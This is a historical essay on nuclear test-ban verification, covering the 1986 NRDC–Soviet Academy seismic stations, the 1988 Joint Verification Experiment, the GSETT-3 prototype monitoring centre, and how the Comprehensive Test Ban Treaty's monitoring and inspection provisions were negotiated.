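Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed to the Soviet Academy on 22 May 1986 that the two organisations monitor the test sites in each other's countries. Six days later, Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, and Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, signed an agreement for American and Soviet seismologists to set up and jointly staff three stations near each country's main test site, initially for a year.

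In an award lecture the next spring, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) said that the NRDC had raised about $1 million in three weeks and that the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had lent most of the first instruments. The first station, at Karkaralinsk, was running on 9 July. By the end of August there were two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu. All three were about 200 km from the Kazakh test site.

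Only the American side of the arrangement was private. On the day the first station opened, the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) committed the Soviet government to support the work and ordered publicity in *Pravda* and on television. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, one of the two California seismologists recruited for the project said he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons for taking part, but that this did not prevent the team from doing valuable experiments.

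At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Gorbachev's moratorium lasted until February 1987. They recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests in Nevada. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) includes an early record of a magnitude 4.6 event 626 km from Karkaralinsk. The P waves stood out clearly from the noise at frequencies up to at least 30 Hz. This was encouraging for detecting decoupled explosions, because decoupling weakens the signal less at high frequencies, but a magnitude 4.6 event is far larger than a small decoupled test.

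The Nevada recordings helped with the dispute over yields. A P wave travelling between two places weakens by the same proportion in either direction. The American government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could estimate how much the waves weakened under each site by comparing the tests' signals at the Kazakh stations with those at well-calibrated stations elsewhere. Cochran reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He advocated a test ban, but others could repeat the comparison.

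The team also recorded chemical explosions of known size. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced the record of a 10-ton explosion, made 255 km away. The explosion's signal is clearly visible even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same time. A similar explosion took place in the United States in April 1988. Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* describes it as 10 tons of TNT under the Nevada desert.

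When Soviet testing resumed, the military insisted on closing the stations for each explosion. An officer flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and another came the day after to let the team restart them. Travel between the remote stations was so slow that they were shut about half the time between late February and mid-April 1987. Cochran argued that the closures did not matter for the project's main purpose, which was to show that scientists could verify the absence of secret tests. He also pointed out that the NRDC was now getting advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had not previously announced.

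The American government obstructed the other half of the exchange. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned station sites around Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method for measuring yields on site. The Soviet government refused because it did not want to endorse American demands for new verification terms. When the seismologists came to California in November 1986, they had to choose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps. The University of Nevada began recording at the three sites the following February without them.

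The project still had some political effect. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) credits it with persuading several moderate members of Congress that Soviet attitudes were changing. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure just before the Reykjavik summit in October.

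### The Joint Verification Experiment

The official experiment began with specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories, whom both governments had sent to Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats with the deadlocked Threshold Test Ban Treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the two sides decided to stop debating each method's accuracy and try the methods on real nuclear explosions. Their governments agreed to this at the Washington summit that December.

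CORRTEX stands for "continuous reflectometry for radius versus time experiments". Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole drilled beside the one containing the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it. Instruments at the surface track how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. A larger explosion drives a faster shock at a given distance, so analysts can calculate the yield if they know the properties of the rock.

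American officials claimed an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kt. Soviet scientists objected that the error could reach a factor of two or more if the inspecting side did not know exactly where the device was or what rock surrounded it. This objection was valid if the host intended to cheat, because the host would supply much of that information. The method also brought foreigners uncomfortably close to a weapon test, since the useful measurements for explosions of 75 to 150 kt come from a few tens of metres away.

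Seismic methods did not need a permanent foreign presence, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to be about as accurate as CORRTEX once they were calibrated with explosions at the Soviet site. CORRTEX could supply the yields of those explosions. The office calculated that combining two independent methods, each with an uncertainty of a factor of two, would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and that combining three would reduce it to 1.5.

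The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with a yield reported at the time as near 150 kt. Each side was to measure the yield with the technique it had proposed, according to a White House statement from that day (Reagan Library, 1988). The second explosion followed near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from both countries attended both tests.

*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) reports an average Lg magnitude of 5.97 from four stations within 750 km of the explosion. NORSAR's array, more than five times as far away, gave 5.969. The two magnitudes agree very closely, but the yield estimate depends on the formula used to convert them. A magnitude of 5.97 corresponds to 118 kt under the relation between magnitude and yield for Nevada, but to about 106 kt under the Semipalatinsk formula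 for P waves. If the uncertainty was a factor of 1.3, an estimate of 118 kt would mean a true yield between about 91 and 153 kt.

NORSAR reported a yield immediately and showed that a distant array could give a reasonable estimate for the part of the site where P waves had caused the most suspicion. Ringdal and colleagues illustrate the problem with P waves using data from the smaller NORESS array in Norway, where the waves gave a magnitude of 5.1 for the Nevada explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one, although the yields were similar. Estimates based on many stations put the effect of the geology under the test sites at only about 0.35, so most of the 1.8 gap probably comes from the particular paths to Norway. Putting 6.9 into the Semipalatinsk formula would give a yield of more than 1,800 kt.

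Lg waves die out quickly under oceans, where the crust is thin, so seismologists could not have used them at the array in Norway to check the Nevada explosion. The geography was much better for Soviet tests. Ringdal and Fyen (1988) compared NORSAR's records with those of a German array for 94 presumed nuclear explosions in the Shagan River area of the Semipalatinsk site. The joint experiment let seismologists connect this series to a test whose yield both governments had measured.

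Most of the technical evidence that the Soviet Union was complying with the 150 kt limit predated the experiment. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told the Senate in February 1987 that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with the limit, and the Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in May 1988. The experiment confirmed this with a measured explosion, which made it harder to accuse the Soviet Union of violations. Ringdal and colleagues write that the controversy over yields disappeared afterward.

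In 1989 Soviet scientists published data on 96 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used announced yields to recalculate the relation between magnitude and yield at the site. Yields announced by the testing government would have been less credible before 1988, when outsiders had no measured Soviet test to compare them with.

### Unofficial, bilateral and multilateral routes

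The GSE could hardly have settled the dispute, because its members had agreed to play down yield and the differences between test sites to reach consensus. The NRDC and the two governments could address these issues because far fewer parties had to agree.

| | Scientists' project | Joint Verification Experiment | GSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agreement to first results | six weeks | eight months | eight years to the first full test |
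| Closest access | about 200 km from the Soviet test site | tens of metres from the device | national stations that governments chose to offer |
| Main restriction | instruments off during Soviet tests | one explosion in each country | dependent on what each government sent |
| Best suited to showing | noise and wave transmission inside the Soviet Union | the accuracy of yield measurements | whether many countries could run one system |

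The scientists' project moved quickly, partly because it required little but mainly because the Soviet leadership wanted it. American seismometers in Kazakhstan supported Gorbachev's case for a joint moratorium. The same project moved slowly where the host government was hostile, as the visa dispute shows. A private organisation could show that a kind of access was possible, but it could not make either government continue it.

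The bilateral experiment gave much closer access but involved more secrecy. The National Archives' *Detailed File Plan* for the US Energy Department lists a separate classified file on the Soviet team in Nevada. Countries without nuclear weapons took no part in the on-site measurements and had to rely on seismic records or on what the two governments told them. The data from the scientists' project were easier to publish and compare, but did not include the Soviet nuclear tests that would have been most useful for settling the yield dispute.

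The GSE was slower than the other two routes, but neither could replace it. Two cooperative explosions could not show whether stations in 34 countries would send usable data on the same day, or whether a centre could turn the data into one reliable bulletin. An arrangement between the United States and the Soviet Union would not have given other governments their own evidence about a test.

The routes also influenced one another, or at least benefited from the same change in Moscow. The Soviet offer to exchange waveforms in the GSE came in the same summer as the Kazakh stations. Soviet members of the group began attending technical workshops outside Geneva, which they had not done for years. In May 1987 Viktor Mikhailov, who later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, visited NORSAR with other Soviet experts to see its new array. *Analysis of IRIS data for Soviet nuclear explosions*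 (Hansen, 1989) reports that by 1989 an American university consortium had four digital stations in the Soviet Union recording Soviet nuclear tests.

### What the measurements contributed to ratification

On the day of the Soviet explosion, the White House said the two tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unobtrusive, and urged the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The statement came too early to be a considered scientific judgement. But the experiment had at least shown that foreign teams could work at both test sites, and it gave the negotiators practical experience for the new verification protocols. The Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990.

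Amramina and Pilipenko go further in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the scientists' project. They argue that scientists achieved what politicians could not, and that the talks revived because of the project and the finding that the Soviet Union had not exceeded the limit. The project probably made it easier for Soviet officials to accept foreign instruments, and it weakened the claim that they never would. But the Soviet government had approved the project from the start, and ratification still required the American administration to agree that verification was adequate.

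Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute was never chiefly technical, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue testing and used doubts about seismology to postpone a complete ban. Paine worked for the NRDC and was hardly neutral, but the events of 1990 support part of their argument. When the Bush administration sent the threshold treaty to the Senate that year, it said it would need a period of implementation, of no fixed length, before it considered any further limits on testing. Better yield measurements had removed an objection to ratifying the threshold treaty, but the administration still did not want a comprehensive one.

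The Soviet Union did very little testing that could be monitored under the new protocols. Its last test at Semipalatinsk was in October 1989, and its last anywhere was on Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate's vote.

### Why yield measurement does not find hidden tests

Under the threshold treaty, the host announced each test and conducted it at a known site, and monitors had to decide whether its yield exceeded 150 kt. Under a comprehensive ban, they would have to watch the whole world continuously for an explosion that the tester was trying to hide. CORRTEX cannot do this, because someone has to drill a hole and install the cable before the explosion. It also works poorly for small explosions, because the measurements have to be made too close to the device.

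Stations inside a country are more useful because they keep recording whether or not the host announces anything. The NRDC expected its borehole instruments to detect explosions of a few tons at the Kazakh test site, but a government that wanted to hide a test would probably hold it somewhere else. Cochran cited a calculation that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a limit of 1 kt even if the explosions were decoupled. Charles Archambeau, who helped make the calculation, led the American scientific side of the project. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismologists disagreed about whether results from a few sites in Kazakhstan would hold for the rest of the Soviet Union.

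Measurements of explosions at test sites made it possible to state more accurately, in kilotons, how large an explosion a seismic network might miss. They helped less with identification. In 1989 Ringdal still knew of no reliable seismic way to tell a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

On 28 December 1988 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of about 0.2 kt at Semipalatinsk and announced it. Ringdal and colleagues know of only two stations outside the country that detected and reported it automatically, the large array and NORESS, both in Norway. The signal at NORESS was almost 15 times the noise, so a much smaller test would still have been visible there. But the two arrays were close together, and a network that required automatic detections at three stations would not have listed the event.

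## The prototype monitoring system, 1995 to 2000

The GSE's first two worldwide tests lasted only weeks. Its third, GSETT-3, began full operation on 1 January 1995 and continued for more than five years. During that time, disks failed, money ran short, and programmers replaced much of the software while analysts were using it.

The group designed the test as treaty negotiations were starting. In March 1994 it sent the negotiators its plan, the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). Its evaluation of the test's first year and a half, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), came out six days before the General Assembly adopted the treaty.

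### One centre and three sources of data

In place of the four centres of 1991, GSETT-3 had one prototype International Data Centre (IDC), in Arlington, Virginia. It received data from three sources:

- Primary stations, at first called Alpha stations, sent their waveforms continuously.
- Auxiliary stations, or Beta stations, stored their waveforms and supplied short segments when the centre's computers asked for them.
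- National data centres sent bulletins of events that they had located with their own networks, known as gamma data.

The continuous waveforms removed a weakness of the earlier tests by letting analysts in Arlington search the primary stations' full recordings for signals that nobody had reported. The national bulletins were mainly useful for checking the centre's results. Thirty-four countries promised to send them, but only 23 had done so by mid-1996.

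The network was smaller than planned. According to Console, the August 1994 plan was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reports that a year after the start, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. By August 1996, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations in 49 countries had taken part at some time, and 60 countries had participated if other kinds of contributions are included. Ringdal, who wrote the NORSAR paper, admitted that recruiting countries had been harder and much slower than expected, and that many joined only with financial or technical help from another country.

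The number of auxiliary stations overstates the coverage. The group had accepted more stations than it needed in North America, Europe and Australia, simply because they were available. Only 38 of them were among the 120 auxiliary stations that the treaty later listed.

The United States hosted the centre. In a 1999 State Department article, *Prototype Center Paves Route for Monitoring Test Ban Treaty*, Porth places it with the Center for Monitoring Research, part of the Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Other governments looked after their own stations, and some national centres could not afford the improvements they wanted.

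An international link for continuous data cost an average of $100,000 a year, and the price depended more on local tariffs than on distance or the amount of data. About 24 auxiliary stations could be reached only by telephone, and the monthly bill for some of them exceeded $5,000. More than 50 others provided data on request over the Internet at no charge to the users, but the group doubted that the Internet would be secure, fast and reliable enough for a treaty.

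### Detecting signals and matching them to events

The first step in Arlington was automatic detection, in which a program searched each station's recordings for signals that stood out from the noise. Staff had to choose the program's frequency bands and thresholds separately for every station. Raising a threshold would let less noise through but miss more small events. In the first five months of 1996, only 6 to 7% of the detections at primary stations became part of an event in the final bulletin.

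The program also estimated when each signal began and what type of wave it was. Analysts accepted 97% of its labels for P waves from distant events, about two thirds for regional waves, and 14% for S waves from distant events. A wrong label would lead the software to search for the source at the wrong distance.

The next step, association, was to work out which signals came from the same event. A P wave can take about 20 minutes to reach the far side of the Earth, so signals recorded many minutes apart may come from the same event. If each of 40 stations detects four signals in 20 minutes, there are more than 600,000 ways to choose three signals from three different stations, and very few of these combinations would come from a single event.

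Seismologists at NORSAR had developed a method called generalized beamforming to deal with this problem. It extends the way an array lines up its sensors' signals to a whole network, and uses detections instead of raw waveforms:

1. The program covers the Earth with a grid of possible sources.
2. For each grid point and each possible time of origin, it calculates when the waves should reach every station.
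3. It looks for detections that fit those times, and also the expected direction and speed where a station can measure them.
4. It takes the source that explains the detections best as a provisional event, sets those detections aside and searches the rest.

The method doesn't try every combination of signals, so its computation grows with the number of grid points and stations instead of the number of combinations. Ringdal and colleagues, two of whom had developed it, call it "a game changer" in global monitoring.

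Even so, some unrelated detections will fit by chance. In the invented example above, each station makes one detection every five minutes. If the program accepts any detection within a 20-second window, each station has about a 1 in 15 chance of supplying an unrelated match, and about half the time at least three of the 40 stations will supply one. If measurements of direction and speed rule out 19 of every 20 unrelated detections, the chance of at least three matches falls to about 1 in 3,000. But the program tests thousands of places throughout the day, so it will still create false events.

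The centre introduced a program of this kind, Global Association, in March 1996. Its main advantage was that it was fast enough to keep up with the data expected from the full treaty network, even on days with many aftershocks, which had overwhelmed the centres in 1991. Events that the automatic system had missed made up 30% of the final bulletin in 1995 and about 15% after the change. The improvement was not due to the new program alone, because the centre had also replaced its signal detector in January.

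### Location and review by analysts

The software located each provisional event from the arrival times and from the directions and wave speeds measured at arrays. It then chose the auxiliary stations most likely to improve the result, requested their waveforms and recalculated the location. After a second round of requests, it produced the best automatic list, about ten hours after the events. In the second half of 1995, the centre sent auxiliary stations about half a million requests.

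The automatic list was still too unreliable to publish as the final result, so a team of 11 seismologists reviewed it and issued the Reviewed Event Bulletin. They normally did this within 48 hours of the end of the day it covered, compared with seven days in the 1991 schedule. To be included, an event needed either P waves at three primary arrays or a high enough combined score for its arrival times, directions and wave speeds.

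Between January and May 1996 the analysts rejected 45% of the automatic events and added others, which made up a quarter of their bulletin. They also changed the location of every automatic event they kept, and the depth of 60% of them. Each analyst completed at least nine events per working day, assuming a five-day week.

Analysts also searched the recordings for events that the software had missed. This was one of the slowest parts of their job, and in 1995 they did not always have time for it. During a large series of aftershocks in February 1996, they used a shortened analysis. In both cases they cut back on the work that would matter most if a government set off a small explosion at a busy time.

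The auxiliary network also helped least with the events the software had missed. The software requested auxiliary data only for events on its own lists, and the analysts could not send requests for the events they added. Partly for this reason, the centre located 37% of the events in the bulletin without auxiliary data. The group recommended a final round of requests after the analysts' review, followed by a second review.

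The centre employed about 65 people, most of them highly specialised. Even visiting seismologists with long experience at home needed six weeks to six months of further training. The group did not expect automatic processing to reduce the number of analysts for a very long time, if ever.

### Keeping the system running

The centre worked around the clock. Its one serious failure was in May 1995, when disks holding its main database failed and it shut down for seven days, even though the system kept duplicate copies. It still produced 20,224 event solutions that year, about 55 a day. The group learned that a new operation usually took a year to work properly.

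Most data losses occurred at the stations, mainly because of power cuts, lightning and broken equipment. Many of the communication links were very reliable. The group thought that 99% of the data from each primary station should reach the centre, but only the French and Japanese data met this target for any long period. Most national centres were staffed only during office hours, so a station that failed on a Friday evening might send no data until Monday. The group could not say whether 99% was achievable at an acceptable cost.

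Governments also had trouble getting data from the centre in Arlington. In 1995 it answered about 5,000 requests but left others unanswered, and delays of several hours were common. It sometimes deleted a reply before the country that requested it had read it. The group judged this unacceptable for an operational centre. These failures mattered more than they would have in 1991 because there was now only one centre, and any government that doubted its results needed the waveforms to check them.

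### What the network could detect

The group estimated the network's detection thresholds for March 1996 with a computer model that it adjusted to match the performance observed in several regions. The Conference on Disarmament published the magnitudes below. The last two columns give the equivalent yields, calculated with the Semipalatinsk formula and the fixed-depth formula for small explosions.

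| Region | 90% threshold (mb) | Yield, Semipalatinsk formula | Yield, fixed-depth formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west Europe, North America, Central Asia, Australia | about 3.6 or lower | 0.07 kt | 0.16 kt |
| Most of South America | below 4.2 | 0.46 kt | 0.63 kt |
| Most southern oceans | 4.2 to 4.6 | up to 1.6 kt | up to 1.6 kt |

The yields are for tamped explosions in hard rock. A fully decoupled 1 kt explosion (about magnitude 2.6) would have been one magnitude unit below the threshold even in the best-covered regions.

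The magnitudes were uncertain. Body-wave magnitudes in the centre's bulletin were 0.21 to 0.25 units lower than in the US National Earthquake Information Center's bulletin. This made the network look more sensitive than it was when seismologists judged it on its own scale. If the thresholds in the table use the centre's scale, the true yields are about twice as large.

The American bulletin was also becoming less useful as an independent check. In May 1995 it began to include measurements from GSETT-3, so the two bulletins agreed partly because they shared data. The prototype's bulletin had become much more complete than the American one for small events across the Pacific.

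Three NORSAR seismologists used the large Norwegian array, which was not yet part of the network, as a better check on the network's estimated detection thresholds. NORSAR (1995) lists 207 events that the array detected between January and August 1995 but that were missing from the prototype's bulletin. Most were in the Balkans, the Hindu Kush, the Japan and Kuril region, or the south-west Pacific. Nearly all were smaller than the network's estimated 90% threshold in those areas, which was magnitude 4 or more, so the seismologists concluded that the estimates were about right.

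The list of missed events supports the estimates only weakly, because it does not show what share of all events the network missed, and the magnitudes came from a single array. Only 11 of the 207 missed events were in the American bulletin, although the NORSAR analysts believed all 207 were real. Twelve occurred in or near the Balkans on 17 May, during a series of earthquakes in Greece, and the largest of these had a magnitude of 4.2. Misses near the threshold are normal, but a potential violator would notice if they tended to happen during earthquake sequences.

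In his 1996 paper, Ringdal argued that results from well-covered regions gave confidence that the network could do as well elsewhere once it had the planned stations. This was reasonable for detection, since the model had worked where the group could test it. But the group had no similar observations for most of Africa or the southern oceans, and a new station might be noisier than the model assumed. Some primary stations already in the network contributed little because they were noisier than assumed.

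### How accurately it located events

The prototype usually missed its target for locating events. The target was a 90% error ellipse of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows for an inspection.

| Magnitude (mb), January to May 1996 | Events | Ellipse under 1,000 km² |
|---|---|---|
| below 4.0 | 7,531 | 15% |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | 2,915 | 28% |
| 4.5 to 5.0 | 602 | 57% |
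| 5.0 to 5.5 | 111 | 91% |
| above 5.5 | 25 | 100% |

Most events about the size of a tamped 1 kt explosion had error ellipses too large for an inspection, and some ellipses covered more than 100,000 square kilometres. Small events were harder to locate because fewer stations recorded them, and those stations were often all on one side of the event.

Location accuracy varied even more than detection. For an event of magnitude 4, the estimated radius of uncertainty was less than 30 km in Europe, North America and Australia. It was more than 400 km over most of the southern oceans and Antarctica, which corresponds to an area of more than 500,000 square kilometres.

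The ellipses could also be wrong, because they were based on standard travel times and seismic waves travel faster through some regions than others. Comparisons with national bulletins showed that the true position often lay outside the ellipse. Adding stations would shrink the ellipse without correcting this error, so the centre could report a small ellipse that missed the true position.

To correct location errors, seismologists have to calibrate the network region by region, using events whose positions they know independently, such as blasts at known mines or earthquakes inside a dense local network. Small trials had improved locations substantially. Extending the calibration to the whole world would take years, and progress would be slowest in regions with few earthquakes, because they had few known events to use.

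### Identification and protection against tampering

The prototype added little to the evidence on identification, which the group had neglected in 1991. The centre calculated surface-wave magnitudes for fewer than 8% of events in early 1996, so governments could seldom compare them with body-wave magnitudes. For 70% of events, the software or an analyst assigned a depth, usually zero, without calculating it. A reported depth of zero therefore did not show that an event was shallow enough to be an explosion.

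The group intended the centre to issue a second bulletin that screened out events with the characteristics of earthquakes or other non-nuclear sources. By August 1996 it had shown that such screening was possible in principle, but had almost no practical experience with it. The centre had also not begun routine threshold monitoring, which continuously estimates the largest event that could have gone unnoticed. NORSAR had tried this method at Novaya Zemlya in 1992.

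The prototype also had no general defence against false data. In a field trial, equipment at one sensor digitally signed its data with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key could check that the data had not changed on the way. The trial system also made attempts to reach the sensor or the signing equipment easy to detect. The group wanted signatures at all primary stations, but this required new hardware and more money. In the meantime, GSETT-3 relied on its volunteer participants to send honest data.

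The GSE both supervised and evaluated the test. It assigned the evaluation to a separate working group, and Ringdal thought it an advantage that the evaluators knew the system well but did not run it. They still belonged to the GSE, which had designed the system. For the treaty's permanent centre, the GSE recommended regular reviews by independent experts from outside the centre.

It also wanted the prototype's staff to spend less time on the daily bulletin and more on calibrating the system and improving procedures. In June 1996 the centre cut interactive analysis to five days a week, although it still planned to cover data from all seven days. Continuous operation had exposed most of the system's faults, but it also left staff less time to fix them.

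### The move to Vienna

After the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build the permanent system. The Arlington centre kept running in the meantime, and its programmers added new functions every few months. The centre had been designed for seismic data but began to process data from other kinds of sensor. North and Stead report that by 2000 it had acquired data from more than 200 facilities: seismic stations, underwater sound sensors, detectors of low-frequency sound in the air, and samplers of radioactive material. According to Console, more than 50 countries ran stations, supplied data and bulletins, or sent staff, and the reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events.

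On 20 February 2000 the new IDC in Vienna took over responsibility for the bulletins and data distribution, which ended GSETT-3. The prototype's programmers continued to send software releases to the Vienna centre until early 2002. Many of the analysts and engineers trained in Arlington later worked for the centre or advised the commission on verification.

The software would have been much less useful without experienced staff. The group had written about 1,000 pages of documentation, partly so that national centres could reproduce the prototype's results. By 1996 some sections were already out of date because the staff could not keep up with changes to the programs. Settings for individual stations, and the judgement needed to reject nearly half of the events the software identified automatically, were easier to teach on the job than to write down.

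The new centre in Vienna also took over the problem of locating seismic events accurately. According to NORSAR's *Seismic Event Location Calibration* (2001), 65 technical experts met in Oslo in April 2001, more than a year after the handover, to review progress on regional travel times for the centre's bulletins.

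## What the treaty negotiators took from the research

When the Conference on Disarmament opened negotiations on a comprehensive test ban, it instructed the negotiators to take the GSE's work into account. Its mandate of 25 January 1994 called for a treaty that was "universal and multilaterally and effectively verifiable". The negotiators also had to consider all existing proposals and future initiatives, but the mandate named no earlier work except the GSE's. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report on the talks from a British disarmament institute, reprints the mandate in full.

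Comparing the group's plans with the treaty text shows more about what the negotiators used than the mandate does, because they could have considered the group's work and still rejected it. The reasons for their decisions are harder to establish, because the accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Ringdal and Mykkeltveit of NORSAR took part in the technical talks after years in the GSE. ACRONYM's observers had less reason to praise the group, but they openly wanted a treaty.

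### From the GSE's plans to the treaty text

In March 1994, members of the GSE presented their plan for GSETT-3 to the negotiators. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators saw they could transfer the design of the GSETT-3 data centre directly to the treaty organisation and save a good deal of money. Late that year, the negotiators formed an expert group under Peter Marshall, a British scientist, to design the International Monitoring System (IMS). Many of the group's members came from the GSE.

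| Element | GSE's plans and tests | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main stations | 58 planned for GSETT-3, sending waveforms continuously | 50 primary stations, sending waveforms continuously |
| Supporting stations | 128 proposed for the treaty, sending waveforms on request | 120 auxiliary stations, sending waveforms on request |
| Data centre | four in 1991, one from 1995 | one, within the treaty organisation |
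| Access to waveforms | every participating country | every member state |
| Deciding what an event was | each country for itself | each member state for itself |

Many of the stations were also the same. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that 41 primary stations were taking part in GSETT-3 at the end of 1995, and that 30 of them were on the negotiators' list. The other 20 places on the list were for stations that had not yet joined the test. Scientific records influenced some of the choices. In southern Norway, the negotiators preferred NORSAR's large array to the newer NORESS because it had a longer history and a richer archive of nuclear explosions.

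The negotiators kept the GSE's method for the auxiliary stations but set a stricter standard. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires the stations' data to be "immediately available through on-line computer connections", which ruled out the prototype's telephone-only links. The protocol leaves the technical requirements to an operational manual, which lets the treaty organisation change technical details without amending the treaty. Ola Dahlman, the GSE's chairman, had pointed out in 1995 that the manuals written for GSETT-3 would be useful for such a manual.

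All delegations agreed that every member state should have equal access to the raw data. A 1995 draft of the preamble also mentioned the need to make verification data public. The final preamble, which ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reprints, contains no such passage.

The negotiators also took people and working habits from the GSE. Jenifer Mackby was secretary of both the GSE and the negotiations. When the treaty's Preparatory Commission set up a working group on verification in 1997, it drew on the GSE's experience and chose Dahlman as chairman, a post he held until 2006.

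### Bargaining over station sites

The negotiators had asked the GSE to propose the auxiliary stations, so agreeing on them should have been a formality. By late 1995 Marshall believed he had agreement on 119 of the group's 128 stations. China then asked for another underwater listening station, north of Norway. Russia refused, and other countries did not want to renegotiate the underwater network.

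Marshall called a break, and Ringdal and Mykkeltveit worked out a substitute, a seismic station on the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen. When sound travelling through the ocean reaches a steep shore, some of it becomes a seismic wave that a seismometer on land can record. New Zealand had used the same effect to record French nuclear tests from the island of Rarotonga. A station on Jan Mayen could therefore do part of what China wanted while counting as an auxiliary station. The other delegations accepted the proposal. This is the two Norwegians' account of their own success, but Jan Mayen is on the treaty's list.

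In January 1996 Russia reopened the argument by asking for seismic and radionuclide stations at the test sites of the nuclear weapon states. It complained that the planned network would monitor its site, Novaya Zemlya, more closely than the American site in Nevada. The complaint had merit, because analysts could already use the arrays in Norway and Finland to rule out very small explosions at Novaya Zemlya. China called any closer monitoring of its site at Lop Nor "excessive and unacceptable". According to ACRONYM, most delegations would probably have accepted the Russian request if it had come before they settled the list.

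The five nuclear weapon states settled the matter among themselves by swapping stations in the primary network, which stayed at 50 stations. They added an array at Mina, about 250 km from the Nevada site, and reduced a Californian station to auxiliary status. In Kazakhstan they promoted Makanchi, near the Chinese border, and demoted Aktyubinsk in the west. Both changes probably improved monitoring of the two test sites. But the nuclear powers made them to equalise the scrutiny they faced, which was not one of the GSE's design criteria.

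Earlier drafts had listed four Indian stations, but India objected to the treaty's terms on disarmament and entry into force and refused to have any of its stations named. The final list has four entries marked "to be determined", and their place in the alphabetical order shows that they were India's.

### Inspections and national intelligence

Governments had argued in 1963 over how many inspections to allow each year, but by the 1990s the dispute was over who could start one and on what evidence. The GSE's work was relevant mainly to locating events, because the treaty limits the area that inspectors may search.

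Diplomats described the two ways of approving an inspection in terms borrowed from the chemical weapons talks. Under a "red light" procedure, an inspection would go ahead unless the Executive Council, a committee of member states, voted to stop it, while a "green light" procedure required the Council to vote for it first. The United States wanted a quick first phase under the red-light rule, followed by a more intrusive phase with drilling. China, India, Pakistan and Israel wanted inspections to be a last resort after compulsory consultations. China's proposed timetable could have delayed an inspection by three weeks.

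Delay mattered because some of the evidence disappears. A group of experts reported in December 1994 that aftershocks and escaping radioactive xenon should be looked for within a month, and preferably in the first weeks. ACRONYM gives half-lives of 9 hours for xenon-135, 5 days for xenon-133 and 35 days for argon-37. After three weeks, decay would leave practically no xenon-135, about 5% of the xenon-133 and about two thirds of the argon-37. Waiting would therefore make a test harder to prove, but not impossible. Pakistan replied that a well-concealed explosion would leave very little of the short-lived evidence anyway.

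The negotiators were equally divided over national technical means, a term that covered anything from a country's own seismic stations to spy satellites and intercepted messages. The United States, Russia and most European states wanted governments to be able to use information from these sources when requesting an inspection. They argued that an evader could calculate the chance of escaping detection by a published network but could not know what foreign intelligence services might detect.

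China and Pakistan objected that only a few countries had these sources and that they could use them selectively. In the preceding months, there had been reports, based on American intelligence, that India was preparing a nuclear test and that Russia might have conducted a small one. Both governments denied the reports, and the United States had not let others interpret the evidence. South Africa proposed that a government relying on such evidence should give the unprocessed information to the treaty organisation. France suggested a red-light rule for requests that used IMS data and a green-light rule for those that used only national data.

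In April 1996 ACRONYM predicted that the non-aligned states would accept the use of national intelligence in return for a green-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if the Council votes for it. The final treaty contains both. Article IV lets states use national technical means in ways consistent with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. An inspection needs 30 votes on the 51-member Council, which is more than a simple majority of 26 but fewer than the 34 needed for most other decisions of substance.

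American negotiators called the use of national intelligence a "treaty breaker", because they did not expect Congress to approve a treaty that ruled it out. The final text allowed it, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

### Why the treaty leaves judgement to states

The data centre is part of the Technical Secretariat, the treaty organisation's permanent staff. According to the CTBTO's official treaty booklet (2023), the Secretariat receives, processes, analyses and reports on the monitoring data. Any member state can raise a concern about another's compliance. The Executive Council then consults the countries involved and may ask one of them to fix the problem by a set date, or take the matter to the Conference of all member states, which reviews compliance. The Secretariat supplies evidence throughout but has no vote.

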